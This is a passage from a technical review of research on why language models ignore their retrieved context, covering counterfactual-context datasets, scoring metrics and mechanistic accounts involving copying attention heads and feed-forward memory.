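# Testing why language models ignore their context: counterfactual-context datasets and the copying-head and feed-forward accounts

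## Two sources of an answer, and what the mechanistic account predicts

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer with those documents in its prompt. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It can also answer many questions without documents, because training leaves facts in its weights, the adjustable numbers of the network. Whatever the model can state from its weights alone is its parametric memory. This memory has gaps and goes out of date, so developers add retrieval to compensate. But models often ignore the text they receive when it conflicts with what they learned in training, as Augenstein (2025) describes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*.

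Suppose a company has changed its chief executive. The search system finds the announcement, which is correct and answers the question, but the model still gives the old name. Context-unfaithful generation is output that contradicts the supplied text or has no support in it. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studies only cases where this happens even though the documents are accurate and relevant. It distinguishes these cases from mere conflict between the document and the model's memory, which does no harm when the model follows the correct document.

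A model can also go wrong by following its document. If the search system returns last year's staff page and the model repeats the old name from it, the answer is faithful to the context but false. This is a retrieval error, meaning that the retrieved document is irrelevant, insufficient, outdated or wrong. It matters which failure a change is meant to fix, because making a model follow documents more closely also tends to make it repeat more of their mistakes.

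### Why the test needs a false document

In the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?", the first sentence is a counterfactual context, which is text that a researcher has written or altered to contradict the model's memory. The context answer is London, and the memory answer is Warsaw. The researcher finds the memory answer by asking the question without any context, which is called a closed-book test.

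If the document contains the true sentence instead of the false one, the model answers "Warsaw", and the word could have come from the document, from memory or from both. Disabling the part of the network that reads the document would not help much to identify the source, because memory would supply the same word. When the document says "London", that answer comes from the document and "Warsaw" comes from memory, so any change inside the network that switches the model from one source to the other is immediately visible in the output.

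In the RAG failure, the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. The Poland prompt reverses this, and a person would be sensible to answer "Warsaw". Experiments with such prompts apply to real retrieval only to the extent that the model resolves conflicts between document and memory in the same way whichever is true. The process that leads a model to discount an absurd sentence may be quite different from the one that leads it to overlook a correct announcement.

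### The parts of the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something and adds it on, so that for the token at position $i$, after layer $\ell$,

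$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a$ is the output of attention and $m$ the output of the feed-forward layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a channel through which layers communicate: what one layer adds stays there for later layers to read, unless some layer actively deletes it. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

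Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side, and each head does two separable things. Its query-key (QK) weights determine where it looks, that is, how much weight $A_{ij}$ the head at position $i$ gives to each earlier position $j$. Its output-value (OV) weights determine what it writes once it has looked there. The head's output is

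$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

In the Poland prompt, a head at the last position might attend mostly to "London", and its OV weights would then determine how that affects the prediction.

An attention head is a copying head if attending to a token such as "London" makes the model more likely to produce that same token. Elhage and colleagues test for this using only the model's weights. They multiply the embedding, OV and unembedding matrices together to get a table showing how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of every possible output token. In a copying head, tokens tend to raise their own scores, and the table has mostly positive eigenvalues. By that measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a small one-layer model were copying heads. The measure is good evidence but not proof, because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own scores. It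 also covers only what a head writes, so a head can pass the test without ever attending to the document.

Induction heads are a type of copying head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them behaviourally, as heads that predict B after a sequence A B … A. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A head in a later layer then attends to a token whose mark matches the current token, and copies that token.

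Suppose the model begins its reply to the Poland question with "The capital of Poland is". An induction head can then copy "London", which followed "is" earlier in the context. But "is" also occurred in "What is the", so a head that matched only one token would split its weight between "London" and "the". Elhage and colleagues saw signs that some induction heads match further back than one token. Such a head would pick "London", because only one earlier "is" comes after "Poland". If the model instead gives the bare name of a city straight after the question mark, matching the literal pattern doesn't help, and some head has to find the answer by its meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified heads suited to something like this. In addition to token-by-token induction heads, it describes concept induction heads, which attend to the end of a multi-token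 word and copy the whole word.

The feed-forward layer (FFN, also called an MLP) treats each position on its own. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read it as a store of pairs:

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Each key $k_i$ responds to some pattern in the text so far, and the strength of the response sets how much of the value $v_i$ the layer adds to the residual stream. A key that responds to "the capital of Poland is" and a value that makes "Warsaw" a more likely next word would together store the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

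Geva and colleagues found something much looser than a list of facts. They took a 16-layer model, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and had graduate students look for patterns in the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one pattern for every key, but the patterns were things like "ends with the word *substitutes*" or "is about television shows". In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the word that actually followed the key's best example up to 3.5% of the time. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but far below what a list of facts would give. Hundreds of key-value pairs were active at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single pair in it. Yet *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still gives "knowledge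 retrieval module" as one interpretation of the layer.

### Tools for reading and altering it

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate state to convert it into scores over the vocabulary. It can show, for example, that "London" has the highest score after layer 15 and "Warsaw" after layer 25. The same conversion works on the output of a single head or FFN. It is an approximation, and a poor one in early layers, whose vectors may not use the same coding as the final ones.

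A reading shows what is in the stream, but the model may not use it, so researchers also intervene. In ablation, they remove a component and observe the model's output. The crude way is to set the component's output to zero. Feucht and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over 1,024 unrelated documents and disturbs the rest of the network less. A milder intervention multiplies the component's output by a factor below one to suppress it or above one to strengthen it.

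*Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, a survey by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), describes activation patching, which replaces a component's output with the output it had on a different input. For example, one could run the model on the Poland prompt with "London" in the first sentence, run it again with "Paris" there, and replace a single head's output in the first run with its output from the second. If "Paris" becomes more likely, that head was carrying the document's content.

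### Two accounts of where "Warsaw" comes from

In the two-part account of context-unfaithful generation, best known in the form given by Sun and colleagues, attention supplies information from the document, feed-forward layers (FFNs) supply memory, and both contribute to the error. Copying heads either do not attend to the right words, or they do and later layers lose what they wrote. Meanwhile, certain late FFNs, which Sun and colleagues call Knowledge FFNs, add too much parametric memory to the residual stream. In the Poland prompt, the signal for "London" is weak or fades, a late FFN promotes "Warsaw", and the model answers "Warsaw".

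Older work on how models recall facts without a document in the prompt assigns different roles to the model's components. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They first ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on a factual prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct answer is "Seattle". They then ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually makes the correct answer much less likely. In a similar example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. In a third run, Meng and colleagues kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run, to measure how much of the answer's probability this recovered.

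Over 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, FFNs contributed at most 6.6 points and attention at most 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer FFNs retrieve facts about the subject while the network is processing its name, and that attention in high layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

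Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, supplied the second half of that account. They used about 1,200 facts that GPT-2 got right and a similar number for the larger GPT-J. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Using the logit lens, they found that the subject's vector already held many words related to the subject by that point. Most of these words came from early FFNs. In GPT-2, zeroing those FFNs reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

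However, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among these candidates, and attention mostly picked it out. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention layer's output to the last position had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for FFNs. In 30.2% of the attention extractions in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's own weights encoded the link between subject and answer.

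On this account, attention carries memory as well as context. A head at the end of the Poland prompt that attends to "London" supplies the document's answer. A head that attends to "Poland" supplies "Warsaw", because earlier FFNs have already added associations with Poland to that token's vector. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) divides the heads involved in recall into finer types. Some attend to the subject and extract its attributes, others attend to the relation, here "capital", and raise the scores of many fitting answers, and some do both. A head that attends only to the relation would presumably raise the scores of London and Warsaw together, leaving the gap between them about the same.

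One weakness of this account is that both founding studies used GPT models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and got mixed results. Early FFNs dominated recall in the GPT models and most of the LLaMA models, but early attention also contributed heavily in Qwen models. The Qwen result depended on the method. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, holding the most important attention layer in its noisy state reduced the restored effect by only about 8%, against 84% for the FFN, whereas zeroing early attention did substantial damage. Choe and colleagues trust the second test more because, they argue, information can bypass a single blocked attention layer.

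Finding where a model seems to store a fact also does not necessarily show how to control it. Geva and colleagues note, in their study of recall, that *Does Localization Inform Editing?* changed stored facts by editing weights other than those the tracing had identified.

### What each account predicts

The two accounts agree that FFNs hold facts and that attention moves information. They part over which component writes "Warsaw" at the last position. Because every component adds to the residual stream, the contest comes down to a sum. Leaving aside a normalisation step before the unembedding,

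$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{London}) - \text{logit}(\text{Warsaw}) = \sum_{h} c_h + \sum_{\ell} f_\ell + e,$$

where $c_h$ is what head $h$ contributes at the last position, $f_\ell$ is what the FFN in layer $\ell$ contributes there, and $e$ comes from the original embedding. The model favours London when $\Delta$ is positive. For illustration, let the copying heads contribute $+2$ and everything else $-3$. Then $\Delta = -1$, and Warsaw is about 2.7 times as probable as London.

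Ablating a copying head that attends to "London" lowers $\Delta$ under either account, because in both, such heads carry the document's answer. The experiment can therefore show that a head matters for using context, but not which account is right. It also requires prompts on which the head is copying successfully, since ablating a head that has already failed has little effect.

A null result would also be hard to interpret, because models can copy in more than one way. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models on a test with repeated random text. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the token-copying heads of Llama-2-7b, the model could no longer copy nonsense but still copied English words. It also still copied English words when they ablated the concept heads instead, because either set of heads was enough. An answer such as "London" is an English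 word, so a model might still copy it after either ablation.

Suppressing a late FFN is more informative. Under the two-part account, the $-3$ comes from those layers, so halving their output gives $\Delta = +0.5$ and the model switches to London. If the $-3$ instead comes entirely from heads that fetch "Warsaw" from the position of "Poland", halving the late FFNs' output leaves $\Delta$ at $-1$. Geva and colleagues found FFNs promoting the answer for 31.3% of queries, so even the older picture allows a modest effect. It firmly predicts that "Warsaw" will weaken if one suppresses the early and middle FFNs at the position of "Poland", before any head has fetched it.

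The third intervention strengthens a head that carries memory. Suppose one such head contributes $-1$ of the $-3$. Doubling its output takes $\Delta$ from $-1$ to $-2$, so the model favours Warsaw more strongly. A strict reading of the two-part account rules out such a head, because heads only bring in information from the document, and strengthening one should favour London or have no effect. A looser reading could include memory heads as a third contributor, but the account would then no longer predict that strengthening attention favours the document. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) tests directly whether individual heads promote the capital in the context or the memorised one.

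| Intervention on the Poland prompt | Two-part account | Recall through attention |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate a copying head that looks at "London" | London loses ground | London loses ground |
| Suppress a late FFN at the last position | Warsaw loses ground | Little change, or a modest loss for Warsaw |
| Strengthen a head that carries memory | No such head, on a strict reading | Warsaw gains ground |
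| Suppress early and middle FFNs at "Poland" | No definite prediction | Warsaw loses ground |

The sum counts only what each component writes directly at the last position. Removing a component also changes the input to every later layer, and a later layer may compensate for the loss or add to it, so the measured change in $\Delta$ can differ from the component's own term. A single model could also store part of the information behind "Warsaw" in its late FFNs and fetch the rest through attention. The second and third interventions would then both work, and the remaining question would be how much the FFNs and attention each contribute.

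## How counterfactual contexts are built, filtered and scored

### Writing the false text

The Poland prompt is one of 62,992 that *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* builds from a single template. It uses a list of 248 countries and their capitals, plus six alternative names, and puts wrong capitals into the first sentence one at a time. Because every prompt has the same structure, a researcher knows in advance where the false city and the country appear and which two answers to expect. Models gave one of the two expected cities at least 80% of the time. Researchers can create similar conflicts for other facts with CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues released to test edits to a model's weights. It lists a true and a false completion for each statement, and the false version can be put in a prompt.

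In a substitution conflict, a researcher replaces one entity or value in the context and leaves the rest unchanged. Small changes to the template alter what the model has to do. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) uses the sentence "The name of the capital city of Poland is London", then repeats it up to "is". An induction head that matches literal strings can complete this prompt immediately, whereas in the question-and-answer version the model would first have to restate the sentence.

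*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) uses edited versions of real passages to get closer to retrieval. Software labels the answer to a question as a person, date, number, organisation or location, draws another answer of the same type from the dataset, and replaces every mention in the passage. For example, one question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and its passage says that the country declared war on Germany in April 1917. After the edit, the passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan, but the model still answered "Germany". Later studies use the version built on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and call it NQ-Swap.

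Human graders checked samples of 80 to 100 edited passages and judged the replacement grammatical in 84% of cases, compared with 98% for the original text. When asked to highlight the answer, they picked the new entity in 82% of edited passages and the listed answer in 91% of unedited ones. So even a careful reader would not give the context answer for nearly one edited item in five.

The choice of replacement also affects the result. In the capitals study, models adopted an obscure city such as Palikir more readily than a common one such as Beijing. Longpre and colleagues found the opposite with people's names, where models adopted popular replacements more often on questions resembling the training data. Perhaps models adopt Beijing less often because they have learned so firmly that it is the capital of another country. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022)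 tries to make the swaps more realistic by taking replacements from two datasets of alternative answers to the same questions.

A coherent conflict uses a whole fluent passage to support the false answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, built the dataset now known as ConflictQA this way. They first asked a model a question without documents and recorded its answer and the background it gave to support it. They then chose a different answer of the same type and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting that one. For example, the model's answer from memory for the capital of the Kingdom of France is Paris, but the passage names Néma, a town in Mauritania, citing a government website and mentioning a royal palace.

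Unlike the capitals set, ConflictQA also includes questions that the model gets wrong from memory. For example, ChatGPT named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage correctly names Otto Preminger. On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about entities, ChatGPT's closed-book answers were right 44.6% of the time and wrong 44.4% of the time. A score pooled over these items therefore mixes cases where a false document contradicts a correct memory with cases where a true document contradicts a mistaken one, and only the second case resembles the failure that matters in RAG.

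*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConFiQA, which has three sets of 6,000 items. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. GPT-4 writes a true description of each subject, and the researchers then swap the object for another entity, also replacing its aliases and grammatical variants. The first set asks about a single altered fact. The second chains two to four facts and alters one of them, and the third alters every fact in the chain.

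A sample item from the last set asks who is head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the context, Moore is an American citizen and Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The context answer is Komšić and the memory answer is Charles III. But a model could accept Moore's new citizenship and then recall the real American president, who was Joe Biden when Bi and colleagues built the set. That answer draws on both the context and memory, so it fits neither category.

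### What the filters remove

If a document says that London is the capital of Poland and a model answers "London", this shows that the document overrode the model's memory only if the model already knew the answer was Warsaw. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) therefore keeps only capitals questions that the model answers correctly in a closed-book test. Longpre and colleagues used a weaker filter. They kept questions that the model answered correctly when given the original passage, so it may have found the answer there instead of remembering it.

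The results suggest that this happened often. The memorisation ratio, which is the share of memory answers among all answers that match either source, was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had appeared in the model's fine-tuning data and 1.5% on questions whose answers had not. Many questions in the second group may have had no memory answer to compete with the document, so the low ratio doesn't necessarily show that the model attended closely to it.

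*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) provides more direct evidence because it kept both the questions a model had answered correctly and those it had answered incorrectly. When the prompt restated the model's earlier answer and then contradicted it, Llama 4 Maverick followed the document on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. Pooling the two groups would overstate how often the model follows the document on questions it had answered correctly. The other four models showed no significant gap between the groups.

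Bi and colleagues took subjects from heavily visited Wikipedia pages, assuming that models know them well, instead of checking what each model knew. The listed memory answer therefore comes from a database and may differ from what the model remembers. In the Bobby Moore example, a model trained before Charles III became king might answer Elizabeth II, which the scorer would count as matching neither the context nor the model's memory.

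One closed-book answer may also be a lucky guess. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked each question $n$ times and dropped it if the most common answer appeared fewer than $n/2$ times. With ten samples, for example, they would drop a question if the most common answer was "Warsaw" but it appeared only four times. Xie and colleagues tested whether an answer was stable by giving the model its own supporting passage as evidence and asking again. They discarded items for which the answer changed, which on PopQA were 2.3% for Llama2-70B and 16.6% for Vicuna-33B.

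The false passage also needs checking. If it mentions Néma without saying that Néma is the capital, a model that answers "Paris" has not ignored the passage. Xie and colleagues ran every passage through a classifier that judges whether one text entails another, and found it correct in 99% of 200 hand-checked cases. For Vicuna-33B, this check on the opposing passage cut the set from 7,624 items to 3,787. GPT-4 ended with 9,544 items from the same initial 14,267 questions. The two models' scores therefore come from partly different questions, and the set for Vicuna, the weaker model, is more heavily filtered.

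Traces of the old answer are harder to remove. Xie and colleagues give an example where replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" produced a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." despite instructions to answer from the evidence. The rest of the sentence still pointed to the old answer, so a model that relied on the whole context might reasonably give it. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise criticize entity replacement in general for leaving the surrounding text unchanged and producing shallow contradictions.

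Replacing aliases, as ConFiQA does, changes names but not the facts associated with them. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) substitutes invented names, numbers and dates throughout 100 Wikipedia introductions to test how well models reason without familiar facts. To keep each text consistent, a place and the name for its inhabitants had to change together, casualties had to add up to the stated total, and dates had to stay in order. An AI agent drafted the annotations, and human reviewers corrected almost half of its question-answer pairs. The whole job took about 200 hours.

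Even a clean swap between entities of the same type can produce an absurd claim, because the two may have nothing else in common. Jeripity Venkata found an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE listed as the father of Rand Paul, the American senator. When a model's answer contradicts such a claim, the cause may be a plausibility check rather than a failure to process the context.

### Counting the answers

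Suppose a test has $N$ prompts, of which $C$ produce the context answer and $M$ the memory answer. The usual scores are

$$\text{context recall} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{memory recall} = \frac{M}{N}, \qquad \text{memorisation ratio} = \frac{M}{M+C}.$$

The ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither source. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts with 60 context answers, 20 memory answers and 20 others. Its memorisation ratio is 20/80, or 25%. A researcher then suppresses some late FFNs, and the counts become 30, 5 and 65. The intervention has mostly damaged the model, which now follows the document half as often, yet the ratio improves to 5/35, or 14%.

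Published results show the same pattern on a smaller scale. On ConFiQA's single-fact set, Bi and colleagues tested a prompt that presents the document as someone's opinion and adds an instruction. With Llama-3-8B, the memorisation ratio improved from 55.3% to 48.2%, but context recall fell slightly, from 35.8% to 32.7%, and the share of answers matching neither source rose from about 20% to 37%. On the set where every fact is false, Huang and colleagues measured 4.49% context recall and 13.53% memory recall for the same model, so the resulting ratio of 75% is based on only 18% of the answers.

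Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the unmatched answers from ordinary same-type swaps. In 47.5% the model had invented something absent from the passage, and in 17.5% it had picked out an irrelevant phrase. Another 20% were one of the two expected answers in a different form, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", and went unmatched because the scoring rule required an exact match.

Looser matching has the reverse problem, because a reply such as "The document says London, but the capital is Warsaw" matches both answers. When Bi and colleagues scored Llama-3-8B on altered Natural Questions passages, 60.7% of responses matched the new answer and 69.5% matched the original, so at least 30% must have matched both. For ConFiQA, they did not count a response towards context recall if it mentioned the original answer or rejected the new one. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by having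 the model choose between the memory answer, the context answer and "uncertain".

Mechanistic studies usually need a finer measure, because an intervention can shift the balance without changing the answer. The logit difference $\Delta$ does this, and it relates directly to the probabilities of the two answers:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{P(\text{London})}{P(\text{Warsaw})}, \qquad \frac{P(\text{Warsaw})}{P(\text{Warsaw})+P(\text{London})} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}.$$

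If London has probability 0.30 and Warsaw 0.10, $\Delta$ is 1.1 and the expression on the right gives 25%, the probability version of a memorisation ratio. Both values are the same if the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, although 96% of the probability now lies elsewhere. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports the two probabilities separately, which shows this drop. A score based on the first token also cannot distinguish two answers that begin with the same token.

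### How the prompt sets the failure rate

Xie and colleagues compared swapped text with written passages on PopQA, using eight models. With the swapped text, models often answered from memory, especially the three closed models (ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2). When the prompt contained two written passages supporting the opposing answer and none supporting the model's own, memorisation ratios ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. With one passage for each side, the ratios rose to 43.0–65.4%.

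Xie and colleagues attribute the first contrast to coherence, but the written passages both lacked leftover traces and argued for the false answer at length. Jeripity Venkata's experiment helps separate these two factors. He used 450 PopQA questions and contradicted the answer to each with a single assertive sentence, which had no surrounding passage to reveal that it was false and no argument to support it.

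In one condition the model saw only the false sentence and the question. In another, the conversation began with the question and the model's closed-book answer. The next message said a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page, as a rough measure of how certain the model's memory is. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence in the least-viewed and most-viewed groups.

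| Model | Document only, obscure subjects | Document only, well-known subjects | After own answer, obscure subjects | After own answer, well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.953 | 0.717 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.946 | 0.710 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.967 | 0.973 | 0.960 | 0.945 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.973 | 0.940 | 0.644 | 0.434 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.947 | 0.720 | 0.846 | 0.538 |

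When given only the document, four of the five models followed it at least 94% of the time, however well known the subject. One sentence can therefore be enough, which suggests that leftover traces in swapped passages reduce context-following more than the lack of a persuasive argument does. The comparison is imperfect because the models are also newer than those of Xie and colleagues, and Jeripity Venkata did not test swapped and fluent passages on the same questions. *Memory vs. Context?* replaced the one-sentence conflict with a coherent passage, and the context answer became more probable in all 31 models it tested, so supporting text has some effect.

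Llama was the exception, because its figure fell across the certainty groups even when it had not first stated its own answer (from 0.947 to 0.720), as well as when it had (from 0.846 to 0.538). For Claude and GPT-5.5, almost all of the difference between obscure and well-known subjects appeared only after the model had stated its answer. Giving these two models "You said" followed by their answer, within a single message, had much less effect. DeepSeek's low figures partly reflect hedging, since 25.5% of its answers in the two-turn condition matched neither source.

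When the conversation already contains the model's answer, the final answer alone doesn't show whether it came from memory or from the context. If the model wrote "Warsaw" in an earlier turn, for example, a copying head can take the word from there. The same is true when the context includes a separate passage supporting each answer. The effect of the subject's popularity suggests that memory still plays a part, because simple copying should not depend on how famous the subject is.

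Instructions had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the five models to use only the document, and all of them followed it essentially every time. When told instead to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 11.8%, Llama 50.6% and DeepSeek 70.8%. A model that answers from memory under the second instruction is doing what it was told. Answering from memory is a failure only if the prompt asks for the document's answer, and a bare question after a false sentence doesn't make clear whether it does.

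ConFiQA scores are just as sensitive. Huang and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B's context recall on the single-fact set from 26.2% to 66.2% with a prompt that combines opinion framing and an instruction. Bi and colleagues measured 32.7% with the same type of prompt on the same model. That gap is larger than most of the effects researchers aim for with mechanistic interventions, and differences in wording, test sample or answer matching could all contribute to it.

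### Too few failures to study

The models rarely ignored the document, which leaves few cases for studying why they do. Given only the document, DeepSeek failed to follow it on about 18 of 450 questions, GPT-5.5 on about 7 and Claude on about 4. If some FFN were unusually active in half of DeepSeek's 18 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from roughly 27% to 73%, too wide to tell a common cause from an occasional one.

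The few failures are also unusual. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model kept its memory answer despite a written passage that contradicted it. They attributed 34 of these to flaws in the item, because the passage was ambiguous, the question asked about common sense that no passage could plausibly overturn, or the question's wording strongly suggested the original answer. Llama kept its memory answer against a lone document on 60 questions. It had answered most of these correctly from memory, and a minority involved impossible claims like the Assyrian father. A component that is more active in such cases might be responding to a famous subject or an absurd sentence, and have no general role in overriding documents.

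Interventions also have little room to help when models almost always follow the context. If a model already gives the context answer 96% of the time, suppressing an FFN can add at most four percentage points, but it can easily do damage. Researchers can get more failures by using older models, swapped passages or less explicit instructions, but then they may be studying leftover traces in the passages or an unclear request. In one set of experiments, Li and colleagues reverse the goal by treating the false context as misleading and trying to restore the memory answer. This gives them plenty of cases, since models almost always follow the context under coherent conflicts. However, a successful intervention in these experiments makes a model resist a document, whereas fixing the RAG failure requires making the model follow one.

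Researchers can also collect natural failures, as Huang and colleagues do by looking for questions where a model's stable closed-book answer conflicts with an accurate document. Or they can keep the constructed prompts and measure $\Delta$ on all of them, including those where the model follows the document, which yields thousands of usable cases. But a component that shifts $\Delta$ when the model copies correctly may not be the one that goes wrong when the model fails.

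## Attention-head experiments with one-sentence conflicts

Recent models rarely ignore a single false sentence in their context, but older ones often do. On the capitals prompts, Pythia-1.4b, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 2023, gave the memory answer 43% of the time and the context answer 26%. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 used models of roughly this generation to look for the components that lead a model to answer "London" or "Warsaw". All three found that much of the competition between the two answers takes place in attention. Later replications qualify these findings, mainly by showing that an attention head's role can change with the model, the prompt and the topic.

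### One head and the world capitals

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick tested Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and the four sizes of GPT-2. Pythia's training data is public, so they could count how often each country and capital occurs in its 210 million documents. Models gave the memory answer more often for frequently mentioned countries. Larger models also gave it more often. This preference appeared first for the most frequently mentioned countries, then spread to rarer ones as model size increased. *Memory vs. Context?* found the size trend again across 31 models, but the country-frequency trend in only 17 of them.

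Yu and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. For each head $h$, they took the vector $o_h$ that it adds to the residual stream and compared it with the unembedding vectors $u$ of the two cities:

$$c_h = o_h \cdot (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}}).$$

This is the head's term in the sum for $\Delta$, so a positive value favours "London" and a negative one favours "Warsaw". Yu and colleagues computed it for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from the context and half from memory. Several heads pushed consistently in one direction. They multiplied each candidate head's output by a factor $\alpha$ and kept the memory head and the context head that changed the most answers.

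The memory head was head 7 in layer 15, and scaling its output had the most effect with $\alpha$ at about −0.7. A negative factor reverses the head's output instead of removing it. If the head normally contributes −1 to $\Delta$, setting its output to zero raises $\Delta$ by 1, but multiplying it by −0.7 raises $\Delta$ by 1.7. The experiment therefore shows how far scaling this head can shift the model's output, which is more than the head normally contributes.

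On all 62,992 prompts, the reversal raised context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memory answers from 43% to 4%. It worked about equally well for common and rare countries. The other interventions had smaller effects. Strengthening the context head raised context answers by about 12 percentage points and cut memory answers by about 20. Strengthening the memory head raised memory answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough in this case, because FFNs also hold facts.

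Much of the large effect came with a change in how the model phrased its replies. Yu and colleagues let the model write a sentence and counted a city wherever it appeared. The number of replies beginning with "The capital of", the country and "is" rose from 7,961 before the intervention to 57,440 after it. Of the latter, 92% gave the context answer, which accounts for about 84 of the 86.2 percentage points. That opening lets an induction head copy "London", so reversing the memory head may mostly have made the model repeat the first sentence of the prompt. Before the intervention, the model named neither city in 31% of cases, and 77% of those replies repeated the country, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda", so many of the original failures were not recall of the memorized capital.

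To see what the memory head can output, Yu and colleagues also decomposed its OV matrix into separate directions and converted each one into a list of words. Many of the lists were geographical, such as one containing "Italy", "Giovanni" and "Naples". A head specialised in geography would help explain why the same setting failed on CounterFact, which covers many subjects. On that dataset, context answers and memory answers both became rarer, and invalid answers became more common.

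However, this kind of decomposition leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary, so the word lists don't show whether the head raises "Warsaw" or lowers "London". The score $c_h$ doesn't show it either, because it is the difference between the head's effects on the two words.

### Heads that lower the context answer

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) separated these two possibilities. They turned CounterFact statements into prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the context answer is "Google" and the memory answer is "Apple". They used 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and another 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B.

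GPT-2 preferred the context answer on 96% of its prompts and Pythia on about 70%. Ortu and colleagues meant to keep only facts that each model could complete correctly without the context. But Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* that GPT-2's top answer without the context was right for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. On the other prompts, the context answer faced weaker competition than the design assumed, or no competition at all.

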